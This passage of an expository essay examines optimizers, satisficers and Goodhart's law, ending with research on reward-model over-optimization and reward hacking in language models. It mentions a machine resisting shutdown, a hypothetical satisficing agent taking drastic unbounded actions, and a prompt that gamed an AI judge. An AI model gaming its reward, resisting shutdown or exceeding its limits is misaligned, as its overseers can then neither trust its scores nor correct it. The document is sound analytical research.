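The random-draw baseline covers one-shot solvers. If $x$ can take 1,024 different values, finding the best one counts as 10 bits of optimization, however the program found it. Every maximizer is therefore also an improver by this baseline, unless all its options are equally good. A maximizer may not be an improver when the baseline is an earlier state, because it may have no earlier state or may already be in the best one.

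### Solving problems and acting on the world

The difference between maximizing and improving is separate from Skalse's distinction between solving a problem internally and acting on the world, though the two are easy to confuse. *Two senses of "optimizer"* describes a simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The agent comes to push its environment in a consistent direction, although it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

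Some commenters on the post reply that every computer is a physical object, so solving a problem inside it already changes the world. Skalse answers by comparing a computer that solves optimization problems very quickly with one that also tries to stop people from switching it off. The two machines are clearly different, and the harmless one might be better at solving optimization problems.

Systems that act on the world can be maximizers too. A chess program that plays endgames from a table of solved positions picks the best available move each time, and its moves change the game.

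### Direct and amortized optimization

The other difference concerns when a system does the work. A *direct* optimizer searches for a good option each time it faces a new situation $s$. If it searches perfectly, it returns

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a U(s, a)$$

*Amortized* optimization does most of the work in advance. In the simplest version, someone collects many situations $s_i$ with good solutions $a_i$ and trains a function $f_\phi$ to predict the solution from the situation, by choosing parameters $\phi$ that make the total error $\ell$ small:

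$$\min_\phi \sum_i \ell(f_\phi(s_i), a_i)$$

In a new situation, the system just computes $f_\phi(s)$. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses. Amos (2022) says in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that these methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch.

A delivery firm could search for a route every morning, or it could train a network on several years of parcels and their shortest routes. The network would be amortized because it draws on past solutions instead of searching, not because its routes would often be slightly too long. A table of the shortest route for every set of parcels would always give the best route, also without searching. A program that tries routes until it finds one under 60 km is a direct optimizer because it searches, even though it is only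 a satisficer.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that the difference matters for safety. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can act very differently from before, whereas an amortized one depends on how its learned function extends to new cases. Suppose the map shows a shortcut where there is no road. The program that searches every morning will probably send the van there the next day. The trained network probably won't, but it is also less likely to find a real shortcut when the council builds one.

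Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo used learned functions to suggest moves and judge positions, and these guided its search. People seem to do something similar, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new. The essay also warns that a learned function might come to contain a direct optimizer if searching is the best way to predict the solutions.

### What the improvement sense can predict

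The improvement sense covers many things that the strict sense leaves out, such as gradient descent that stops short of the minimum, evolution, thermostats and people who settle for a decent flat. But knowing that a system is an optimizer in this broader sense is less useful for predicting what it will do next. All three programs had the same 10 bits of optimization on the original 1,024 routes, yet they would respond differently if someone added a 44 km route across a frozen lake. The program that measures every route would take the new one. The program that accepts anything under 48 km would take whichever of the two acceptable routes it drew first, so it would cross the lake about half the time. The program with the stored route would never cross it.

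Flint's version does support one useful prediction, that the system will undo disturbances. That could matter a great deal to someone who wants to correct or stop it. But a system can return to a target without going to an extreme. A thermostat that brings a room back to 20 °C doesn't go on to heat it to 40 °C. So this prediction doesn't by itself support premise 2.

A formal definition can also cover both weak and strong optimization even when the results based on it concern only the strong end. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a value function, a starting distribution over states and a level of power $k$, and returns a new distribution. At $k = 0$, the distribution stays the same. As $k$ rises, the expected value never falls, and as $k$ goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states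 with values near the highest possible. One such rule, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the probability of each state by $e^{k \cdot \text{value}}$ and rescales. Another moves straight to a state with the highest value at any power above zero. The paper calls a value function catastrophic if, in the limit of infinite power, optimizing it always makes things as bad as they can be for people.

In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but gives 1.0 to the setting that makes two trains crash. If all four settings are equally likely at first, the chance of a crash is 25%. Under the Boltzmann rule it is about 31% at $k = 1$, 70% at $k = 10$ and over 99% at $k = 50$. A satisficer that picks at random among the settings it values at 0.6 or more would cause a crash one time in three,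 however powerful it was. It is an optimizer in the improvement sense because, by its own values, it does better on average than a random choice among all four settings. It doesn't meet Cross and colleagues' definition, because more power never brings it closer to the maximum.

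## Satisficing: choosing an option that is good enough

People use "satisficer" for several different rules, and some of them are maximizers with an unusual objective, even though a satisficer seems like the opposite of a system that pushes to extremes. If a route under 60 km is good enough, for example, there is no reason to look for the 47 km one.

### Simon's alternative to economic man

The idea comes from Herbert Simon's work on how people and organizations make decisions. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a chooser who could put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the values consistently and work out which action leads to the best one. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected that there was no evidence that people can do these computations in situations of any complexity, or that they try. He wanted a theory of rational choice for creatures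 with limited information and computing power. The verb "satisfice" appeared a year later in a sequel about the environments such creatures live in, where he concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but don't generally optimize.

Simon's main simplification was to replace a finely graded utility function with one that has only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. One objection is that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both at the same time. He added that if extra money matters less and less to the seller above a certain price, two values may approximate his preferences well enough.

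The simplification changes what the chooser has to compute. Let $S_a$ be the set of outcomes that could follow from option $a$. The chooser looks for some set $S'$ of satisfactory outcomes, and then for an option with

$$S_a \subseteq S'$$

so that whatever happens, the result is satisfactory. This takes no probabilities, and the chooser can ignore most of the options. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. Eight further moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but by looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100. He also compared it to looking for any plan that meets a list of constraints, with "the payoff must be at least this much" added to the list.

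The threshold, which Simon called the *aspiration level*, tends to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A chooser who can't find a satisfactory option may also keep the threshold and look for new options, and Simon thought more persistent organisms would rely more on this search. So the threshold doesn't limit a satisficer's option set, and a satisficer that hasn't found a satisfactory option has a reason to enlarge that set.

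A seller can also calculate the best threshold, as the tenant viewing flats did, and it may change from day to day. Suppose the best offer each day is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day he has to take the best offer he gets, which averages $15,000, so on the second day he should accept $15,000 or more. Waiting until the second day is then worth $16,250 on average, so he should accept that much or more on the first day. Simon derived the general rule for this calculation, but pointed out that using it requires almost complete information about future offers. A seller without that information will start with a high threshold and adjust it as offers come in.

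### Five rules

Later writers kept the threshold and changed the rest. With $U$ for utility and $t$ for the threshold, an agent called a satisficer may follow any of these rules:

- **First acceptable:** examine options in some order and take the first with $U(a) \ge t$.
- **Random acceptable:** draw at random from all the options with $U(a) \ge t$.
- **Expected-utility threshold:** take any option with $EU(a) \ge t$.
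- **Best chance:** choose the option with the highest probability that $U \ge t$.
- **Capped utility:** choose the option with the highest expected value of $\min(U, t)$.

The best-chance and capped-utility agents are both maximizers. The capped agent maximizes the expectation of a function that stops rising at $t$. For the best-chance agent, a commenter on Armstrong (2011), *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, defines a new utility $V$ that is 1 if $U$ passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $V$ is the probability of passing, so an agent that maximizes this probability maximizes expected $V$.

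Both agents therefore gain from every further reduction in doubt, like the paperclip machine that keeps making backups. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, says that an agent with a bounded utility function might keep recounting the paperclips it already has. An agent with an expected-utility threshold of 9 would be satisfied once it was 90% sure of having made ten paperclips.

The first-acceptable and random-acceptable rules are maximizers only in a weak sense. When outcomes are certain, every acceptable option scores 1 on Simon's two-valued function, so an agent that finds one has found an option that maximizes the function. Calling the agent a maximizer is therefore accurate, but this description can't be used to predict which acceptable option the agent will take, and the function gives the agent no reason to keep working once it has one.

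The expected-utility threshold can't be translated in this way. Suppose an agent accepts any option that averages at least 9 paperclips and regards all acceptable options as equally good. It is then indifferent between 9 certain clips and 18 certain clips. If it maximized the expectation of any function of the number of clips, it would also be indifferent between a coin flip for 9 clips or nothing and a coin flip for 18 or nothing. But it rejects the first coin flip, which averages 4.5 clips, and accepts the second, which averages 9.

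### A gamble for $10^{101}$ paperclips

The difference between putting a threshold on an average and averaging a capped score can be enormous. Another commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips and otherwise, let's say, none. The expected number of clips is

$$10^{-100} \times 10^{101} = 10$$

which passes a threshold of 9. An agent that caps the count at 9 before taking the average gets

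$$10^{-100} \times \min(10^{101}, 9) = 9 \times 10^{-100}$$

which is practically nothing. Here is the gamble beside four more ordinary plans:

| Plan | Expected clips | Expected clips, capped at 9 | Chance of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 clips for certain | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 90% chance of 10 clips, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 90% |
| 8 clips for certain | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 50% chance of 9 clips, otherwise none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
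| $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ clips, otherwise none | 10 | $9 \times 10^{-100}$ | $10^{-98}$% |

An agent with an expected-utility threshold is as willing to accept the gamble as 9 certain clips. If the only alternative to the gamble is 8 certain clips, it rejects the 8 and gambles, although the gamble will almost certainly produce nothing. The capped agent takes the 8 clips. The best-chance agent, like the capped agent, takes 9 certain clips over the gamble, but it chooses the gamble over 8 certain clips because a $10^{-100}$ chance of reaching the threshold is better than none. Simon's original procedure would reject both the 8 clips and the gamble, since neither guarantees a satisfactory outcome.

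An ordinary maximizer of expected paperclips would prefer the gamble even to 9 certain clips, so the expected-utility threshold didn't create this flaw but failed to remove it. The modest target of 9 doesn't make the agent cautious, because a huge payoff that almost never happens can raise the average to 9. The capped agent avoids this mistake, but it is still a maximizer.

### Which acceptable option?

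If several options pass the threshold, something else has to determine the choice. Maximizers can also face exact ties for first place, but these are usually rare, whereas a satisficer with a low threshold may have millions of acceptable options.

Armstrong returned to this gap in 2015 and called it the real problem with satisficers. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5, and in one minute it can press a button that makes a single paperclip, which is enough. It could wait and press the button. It could also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything, as long as it would still press the button. All of these plans meet the threshold. The threshold doesn't restrict the agent to doing the minimum required, which is how people imagine a satisficer behaves, so the designer has to define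 that minimum and add it as a separate requirement.

When several options are good enough, Simon's rule selects the first one found, so the choice depends on the order of search. In a house sale, that is the order in which offers arrive. For a chess player who could force mate in several ways, Simon admitted that the choice would be very hard to predict, because nobody had a theory of the order in which players examine moves. With a threshold of 20%, the charity's email program accepts "What your gift paid for" if it reads the staff's four lines from the top and "A letter from the clinic" if it reads them from the bottom. If it starts with the generator's million lines instead, the result depends on the order in which the generator wrote them.

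If the system chooses at random among acceptable options, the result depends on how the options are listed. Suppose 2,000 of the million lines reach 20%, including the 100 lies. A uniform draw then picks a lie 5% of the time. If the generator had written each lie in ten slightly different wordings, there would be 1,000 lies among 2,900 acceptable lines, and the chance would be about 34%. The duplicates make no difference to a maximizer, which would pick a lie either way. Quantilizers, described in a later section, deal with this problem by starting from a chosen distribution of actions.

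The other approach is to rank the acceptable options by something else, such as how quickly they finish the job. One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggested that people usually want satisfaction quickly, and the reply was that the agent is then a maximizer of speed. But an agent that minimizes its side effects once the job is good enough might be just what people want. They would have to define side effects correctly, and the agent would push this measure as far as it could.

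The original threshold also causes trouble if it is set without regard to what is achievable. In a discussion of *defining a proper satisficer*, one participant considers a satisficer whose opponent is trying to lower its score. The satisficer does very little while the threshold is met, but if the opponent makes the threshold hard to meet, it will use everything it has. A commenter replies that people who imagine satisficers generally set the threshold only after looking at what is possible and how hard it is. The restraint that makes satisficing attractive may come from this earlier judgement, which the formal rule leaves out. GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index lists three more posts in which Armstrong worked on the idea in the six weeks after his 2015 complaint, so it evidently wasn't easy to repair.

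### Is it rational to settle for less?

Simon recommended satisficing to choosers who can't find or recognize the best option. The philosopher Michael Slote went further in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, arguing that people can rationally seek less than the best for themselves and sometimes even reject something better in favour of something good enough. His best-known example is a man selling his house who accepts a good price straight away, although he could wait a few days for a higher one with no risk or other drawback. He accepts because a good price is all he wants, not because he is anxious about losing the buyer or finds haggling unpleasant.

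Schmidtz thinks this goes too far, though he regards satisficing as a large part of a sensible life. He distinguishes making one part of your life, such as your housing, go as well as possible from doing the same for your life as a whole. Someone who cares about the whole will often stop house-hunting at "good enough", because the time is better used elsewhere. The better you know what you are looking for, the more sense it makes to stop when you find it, whereas if you know your options well, it may be easy to pick the best. In either case, satisficing needs a reason, because it is a means to some other end.

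Suppose the seller gets two firm offers at the same moment, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000, and would prefer the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to take the smaller offer over the larger one. Slote replies that rational people don't need a reason for every choice, as when someone grabs one of several similar blouses from a wardrobe. Schmidtz agrees that a rational person can do such things, and that it may be rational not to bother deciding, but he denies that this makes it rational to deliberately choose the worse option. He also suspects that we sympathize with the seller who won't wait because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, and that Slote can't stipulate that there is no risk and still rely on that sympathy.

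*We Are Optimizers* separates *instrumental* satisficing, which saves time or effort for something more valuable, from *genuine* satisficing, which has no such purpose. The paper finds Schmidtz's argument about the two offers too quick, because a genuine satisficer may deny that a better price is always a better reason. It tries to show that this denial is unstable. In its example, a seller called Moe has five firm offers, each 20% higher than the one before, with no delay between them and nothing at stake except money. He takes the fourth. He can justify choosing it over the third by saying that it is 20% higher, but the same reasoning would have led him to the fifth.

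Moe could answer that the third offer was below his threshold and the fourth was above it. That explains his choice without claiming that more money is always better, but it doesn't explain why the threshold belongs there. If he defends its position by what the extra money would do for him, he has to explain why the next 20% would do nothing. The argument makes Moe's position harder to defend but doesn't quite show that he contradicts himself.

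The paper's more general argument is a dilemma. Either the satisficer has no reason to prefer the lesser option, in which case the choice isn't rational, or there is a reason, such as the value of moderation or of resting content. If the reason is strong enough to make up for what the satisficer gives up, the lesser option was the best one after all. One of the paper's targets is an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera and decided to stay there, although she would have been happier in Rome. The paper gives Rome 12 units of utility a day and the Riviera 10, with seven days left, one of them needed for the journey, and 2 units lost to hassle:

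$$6 \times 12 - 2 = 70 = 7 \times 10$$

On these figures staying is as good as going, so Greenspan was optimizing. But the tie depends on counting the hassle as 2 units. If it counts as 1, going to Rome scores 71 and staying scores 70, which is closer to what Greenspan described. The dilemma also risks making "optimizer" uninformative, because any reason a satisficer gives becomes part of what she was supposedly optimizing. The dilemma is most convincing when the further value can be identified independently, as when someone stops comparing toothpastes and spends the afternoon with her children.

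This dispute is about whether satisficing is rational, not whether it is possible. The delivery program that returns the first route under 60 km will keep doing so even if Schmidtz is right. His argument would be relevant to the program's behaviour only if something pushed systems towards choices that can be rationally justified. Whether anything does is part of the question of whether satisficers turn into maximizers.

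### When good enough permits too much

In ethics, classical utilitarianism permits only the action with the best outcome, which can require huge sacrifices. A satisficing version permits any action whose outcome is good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version he considers permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose saving ten people from a flood counts as good enough, and an automatic barrier is about to save fifteen. Someone jams it halfway, and ten survive. That outcome is good enough, so the theory permits jamming the barrier, even though leaving it alone would have been easier.

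The flaw resembles the one in Armstrong's button example. In both cases, an option passes the threshold if its result is good enough, even if it does gratuitous damage along the way. Unlike Armstrong's example, Bradley's requires only that the theory permit such an option, not that the agent want anything unusual.

Weber (2025) explains the problem in *When Enough Is Not Enough*. People were attracted to satisficing because morality seemed too demanding, but how good an outcome is often has little to do with how hard it is to bring about. A low threshold lets someone skip an easy action with wonderful results, and a high one may require a terrible sacrifice for a tiny improvement. Richard Yetter Chappell's version sets the threshold on burden instead. An action is permissible if every alternative with a better outcome is both excessively burdensome and more burdensome than the action itself.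 Jamming the barrier fails this test because leaving it alone is better and no harder.

Chappell's repair brings back some maximizing, because among equally burdensome actions it permits only those with the best outcome. Joe Slater objects that what it permits depends on how finely one measures burdens. If acting against a small preference doesn't count as a burden, someone who gives away all their savings acts wrongly by choosing a charity close to their heart that does slightly less good than another. If it does count, a rescuer who has already done more than duty requires is permitted to save two people from a burning building and leave a third whom he slightly dislikes. Weber's own proposal gives up the absolute limit on burdens and keeps the ban on gratuitous waste only if "equally burdensome" is read narrowly.

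## Does extremal Goodhart need a true maximizer?

Extremal Goodhart doesn't require a maximizer. A system that settles for a good enough proxy score can still choose an option where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, and a maximizer with few options may never reach one. The risk depends on where the proxy stops tracking the goal, which options the system can reach, and how it chooses among them.

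### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant describe *regressional* Goodhart as the result of selecting on an imperfect measure. Options with high proxy scores tend to be good, but also overrated. In their simple model, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

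In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal stop agreeing outside the range in which people saw them agree. This can happen in two ways. Someone may have fitted a simplified relationship that leaves out terms too small to notice in ordinary cases but large in extreme ones. Or the true relationship may change past some point, as with the wind gauges that read too low in a storm.

With regressional Goodhart, the chosen option is worse than its score suggests, but in the simple model a higher score still means a better option on average. You can also correct for it in advance by marking high scores down, which is why *Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' rule. With extremal Goodhart, improving the proxy can make results worse on the actual goal, and ordinary data may not reveal the problem, which comes from extrapolating beyond that data.

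(The other two variants are *causal* Goodhart, where someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters test scores, and *adversarial* Goodhart, where another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends.)

Manheim and Garrabrant's basic setup has no maximizer. A regulator sets a threshold $c$ and permits every state whose proxy score is at least $c$. They say this is enough selection pressure to produce both the regressional and the extremal effect.

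### Options from 0 to 100

Suppose a system chooses a whole number $n$ from 0 to 100, and its proxy score is simply $n$. The true value equals the proxy up to 10 and falls after that:

$$V(n) = \begin{cases} n & \text{if } n \le 10 \\ 20 - n & \text{if } n > 10 \end{cases}$$

People have only ever tried numbers up to 10, so as far as they know the proxy is perfect. There is no noise, and therefore no regressional Goodhart. Here is what some different systems would do:

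| System | Choice | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer with options 0 to 100 | 100 | −80 |
| Maximizer with options 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Satisficer with threshold 8, picks at random among acceptable options | anything from 8 to 100 | −34 on average |
| Satisficer with threshold 8, climbs from 0 in steps of 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Satisficer with threshold 8, climbs from 0 in steps of 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Satisficer with threshold 8, starts at 100 and works down | 100 | −80 |

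The random satisficer's threshold is a score that people know to be safe, but 90 of its 93 acceptable options are above 10, so it almost always leaves the safe range. The satisficer that climbs in steps of 1 has the same threshold and options, but it stops before it leaves the safe range. The satisficer that starts at 100 makes the same choice as the maximizer. A maximizer whose option set ends at 10 gets the best result in the table.

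A low threshold also doesn't help if people set it at the wrong level. With a threshold of 50, even the careful climber stops at 50, where the true value is −30.

The random satisficer does so badly partly because most of the numbers are bad. Without any selection, a random pick would exceed 10 in 90 of 101 cases. Now suppose that large numbers are rare, so that half of all draws give 0, a quarter give 1, an eighth give 2, and so on. A satisficer that draws until it gets at least 8 will then exceed 10 only one time in eight, because most acceptable draws are just above the threshold. A maximizer that draws 1,000 numbers and keeps the highest will exceed 10 about 39% of the time, and one that draws a million will practically always do so. In this case satisficing really is safer, but only because of the distribution that the options come from. (Quantilizers rely on such a distribution to limit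 expected cost.)

### A threshold in place of an argmax

The mathematical work on Goodhart's law mostly uses a model in which the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep only the options in the top fraction $\alpha$ by proxy score and ask what happens to the goal as $\alpha$ shrinks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the options with $M > m$ and let $m$ rise. Both look at the average goal among the options that pass:

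$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$$

Conditioning on a high score is a threshold rule, not an argmax. It describes a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options as the threshold for acceptability rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says in a footnote that this conditioning could model such an agent. So the theorems that use it apply directly to satisficers, although people cite them as results about strong optimization.

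Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they vary equally, half of any score is goal on average and half is error. The table compares picking at random from the top fraction of all options with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ options and keeps the highest scorer:

| Selection by proxy | Average proxy score | Average goal | Average goal for best-of-n |
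|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10%, or best of 10 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Top 1%, or best of 100 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| Top 0.1%, or best of 1,000 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.29 |

This is pure regressional Goodhart. The score is always twice the value achieved on the goal, but that value keeps improving. As with the delivery routes, a satisficer can select harder than a maximizer. Here it selects slightly harder in every row, because when you draw 100 options, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the top 1%.

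### When errors can be huge

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are much less rare than under a normal distribution. Formally, its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy enough tail compared with the goal's, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[G \mid M \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[G]$$

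With a high enough threshold, selecting by the proxy does no better than not selecting. This is called "catastrophic Goodhart", although here the goal only returns to its ordinary average. It happens because an extremely high score is more likely to come from an extremely large error than from extremely high real quality. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

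A limit doesn't tell you what happens on the way, however. Suppose a program grades answers whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. It grades them perfectly, except that a fault gives one answer in 1,000 an extra 10 points, whatever its quality. A satisficer picks at random among the answers that reach its threshold:

| Threshold | Share of accepted answers with the fault | Average true quality |
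|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

Raising the threshold first improves the result and then ruins it, even though nothing in the process maximizes. Quality recovers once the threshold rises beyond 10, because even a faulty answer then has to be good to pass. If the threshold keeps rising, quality grows without limit, as the theorem for light tails leads you to expect, but that doesn't help someone whose threshold is 4.

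The fault affects good and bad answers alike, so the mechanism is regressional, meaning that selecting for high scores also selects for error. But someone who had checked the program on 100 answers would probably never have seen the fault, and would find that the scores suddenly became unreliable at the high end, much as in extremal Goodhart. The two variants are easy to distinguish when the noise is normally distributed, but not when errors are rare and huge.

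El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a similar rise and fall when the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. They derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. If $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all the options, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

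For a correlation of 0.9 this is about half of the options, and for 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Keeping the better half of the options is very weak selection, so if real errors looked like this, extremal Goodhart would affect mild optimizers too.

But that rule depends on the goal having an upper limit. When the goal also follows a power law, the damage may not start until selection is much stronger. In one of their examples, the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's, and the proxy turns harmful only when selection reaches roughly the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy keeps getting better as selection increases.

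### When errors depend on the option

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible results of raising the threshold into four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays positively correlated with the goal among the selected options, and the average goal approaches its highest possible value |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the average goal still approaches its highest possible value |
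| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of the highest |
| Strong | The average goal approaches its lowest possible value |

The example with two normal distributions counts as "benign", and independent heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed goal counts as "weak". Papers define these labels differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case "strong" when the correlation among the selected options turns negative, which is a much easier condition to meet.

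In the 0-to-100 example, the error depends on the goal. It is zero up to 10 and $2n - 20$ after that, so it grows exactly where the true value falls. This is typical of extremal Goodhart, which is the claim that the error depends on the kind of option. The examples since then have all assumed that the error is independent of the goal, and models with that assumption leave out the main case of extremal Goodhart.

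Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two settings. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. If the goal varies more than the error, then for large $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the goal makes up about 67% of a high score if the two are uncorrelated, 62% if $c = 0.3$ and 78% if $c = -0.3$. Dependence changes the goal's share of the score, but the outcome stays benign. This is limited reassurance, because the calculation assumes that the variables are jointly normal. Jointly normal variables have the same linear relationship everywhere, so the assumption rules out a change of regime.

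In the second setting, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the goal is small. The outcome is then strong, and the average goal shrinks towards zero, its minimum. Oddly, it shrinks faster when the error's tail is lighter. Very large errors are then rarer, so any that occur are even more likely to belong to options with tiny goal values.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for options more than one unit from the average, and options within one unit have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is unbiased everywhere and its errors are light-tailed. But nearly every option with a very high score is a mediocre one with a large positive error, because excellent options have no error. The average goal therefore stops rising as the score increases.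 Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the best mediocre options need the smallest errors to reach a high score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the errors average zero for every value of the goal but have heavier tails for worse options. The average goal then falls without limit.

They also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score has a true score of only 986, while the highest true score is 56,539.

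### Staying close to the original model

Developers of language models already try to limit this kind of failure. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is a proxy, and developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

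$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. The training target is the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The divergence term penalizes moving away from the original model, in the hope of keeping the trained model's answers where the reward model is accurate.

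Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose a useless answer scores $t$ points above average, and the original model gives it with probability $1/t^3$. If training raises that probability to $10/t$, the average score rises by about 10. When $t$ is 1,000, the trained model gives the useless answer 1% of the time, at a divergence of about 0.15. When $t$ is a million, it gives the answer once in 100,000 times, at a divergence of about 0.0003. The penalty nearly disappears, though the average score is still about 10 points higher, and almost every answer is the same as before. With a light tail, where the original probability is $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 however large $t$ is.

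The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think the result depends on the details of training. They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores but found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only two or three hundredths of a point.

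This suggests that the error in those two models is light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible strings. The result doesn't cover rewards from other sources. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, so an agent rewarded for trading profits could face heavy-tailed error.

### Experiments with reward models

In the standard experiment on over-optimizing a reward model, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimized against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then declined. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

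Best-of-n sampling is an argmax over a small set. Its divergence from the original model is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 8 for $n = 8{,}192$. Nothing trains the language model between draws, so any decline has the same cause as the charity's alarming subject line, a larger option set and a faulty score.

Kwa and colleagues had to explain the decline, because independent, light-tailed error shouldn't cause one. They think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the goal, so the features that inflate a reward model's score also make answers worse. Another possibility is that the reward models in the 2022 experiments had heavier tails than the two they measured. Gao and colleagues discussed answer length as a causal case. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces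 long answers that are no better. They also warned against extrapolating their curves to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows it, but each round helps less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall an "inevitable property" of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n.

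Extremal Goodhart isn't inevitable for every imperfect proxy. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Depending on the error, the true score may keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, as it did with the faulty grading program.

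Distance from the original model isn't a reliable guide to whether a proxy will fail either. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised the pass rate on a judge's test of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. A small change can exploit a nearby flaw in the proxy, and a large change can be harmless if the proxy stays accurate in that direction.

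Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tried best-of-n up to $n = 8{,}192$ and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. In their theory, with $N$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

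$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln N,\, K\}}$$

so the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data. To double it, you would have to square the number of comparisons, roughly speaking. The measured peaks fit the predicted dependence on data well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about equally well.

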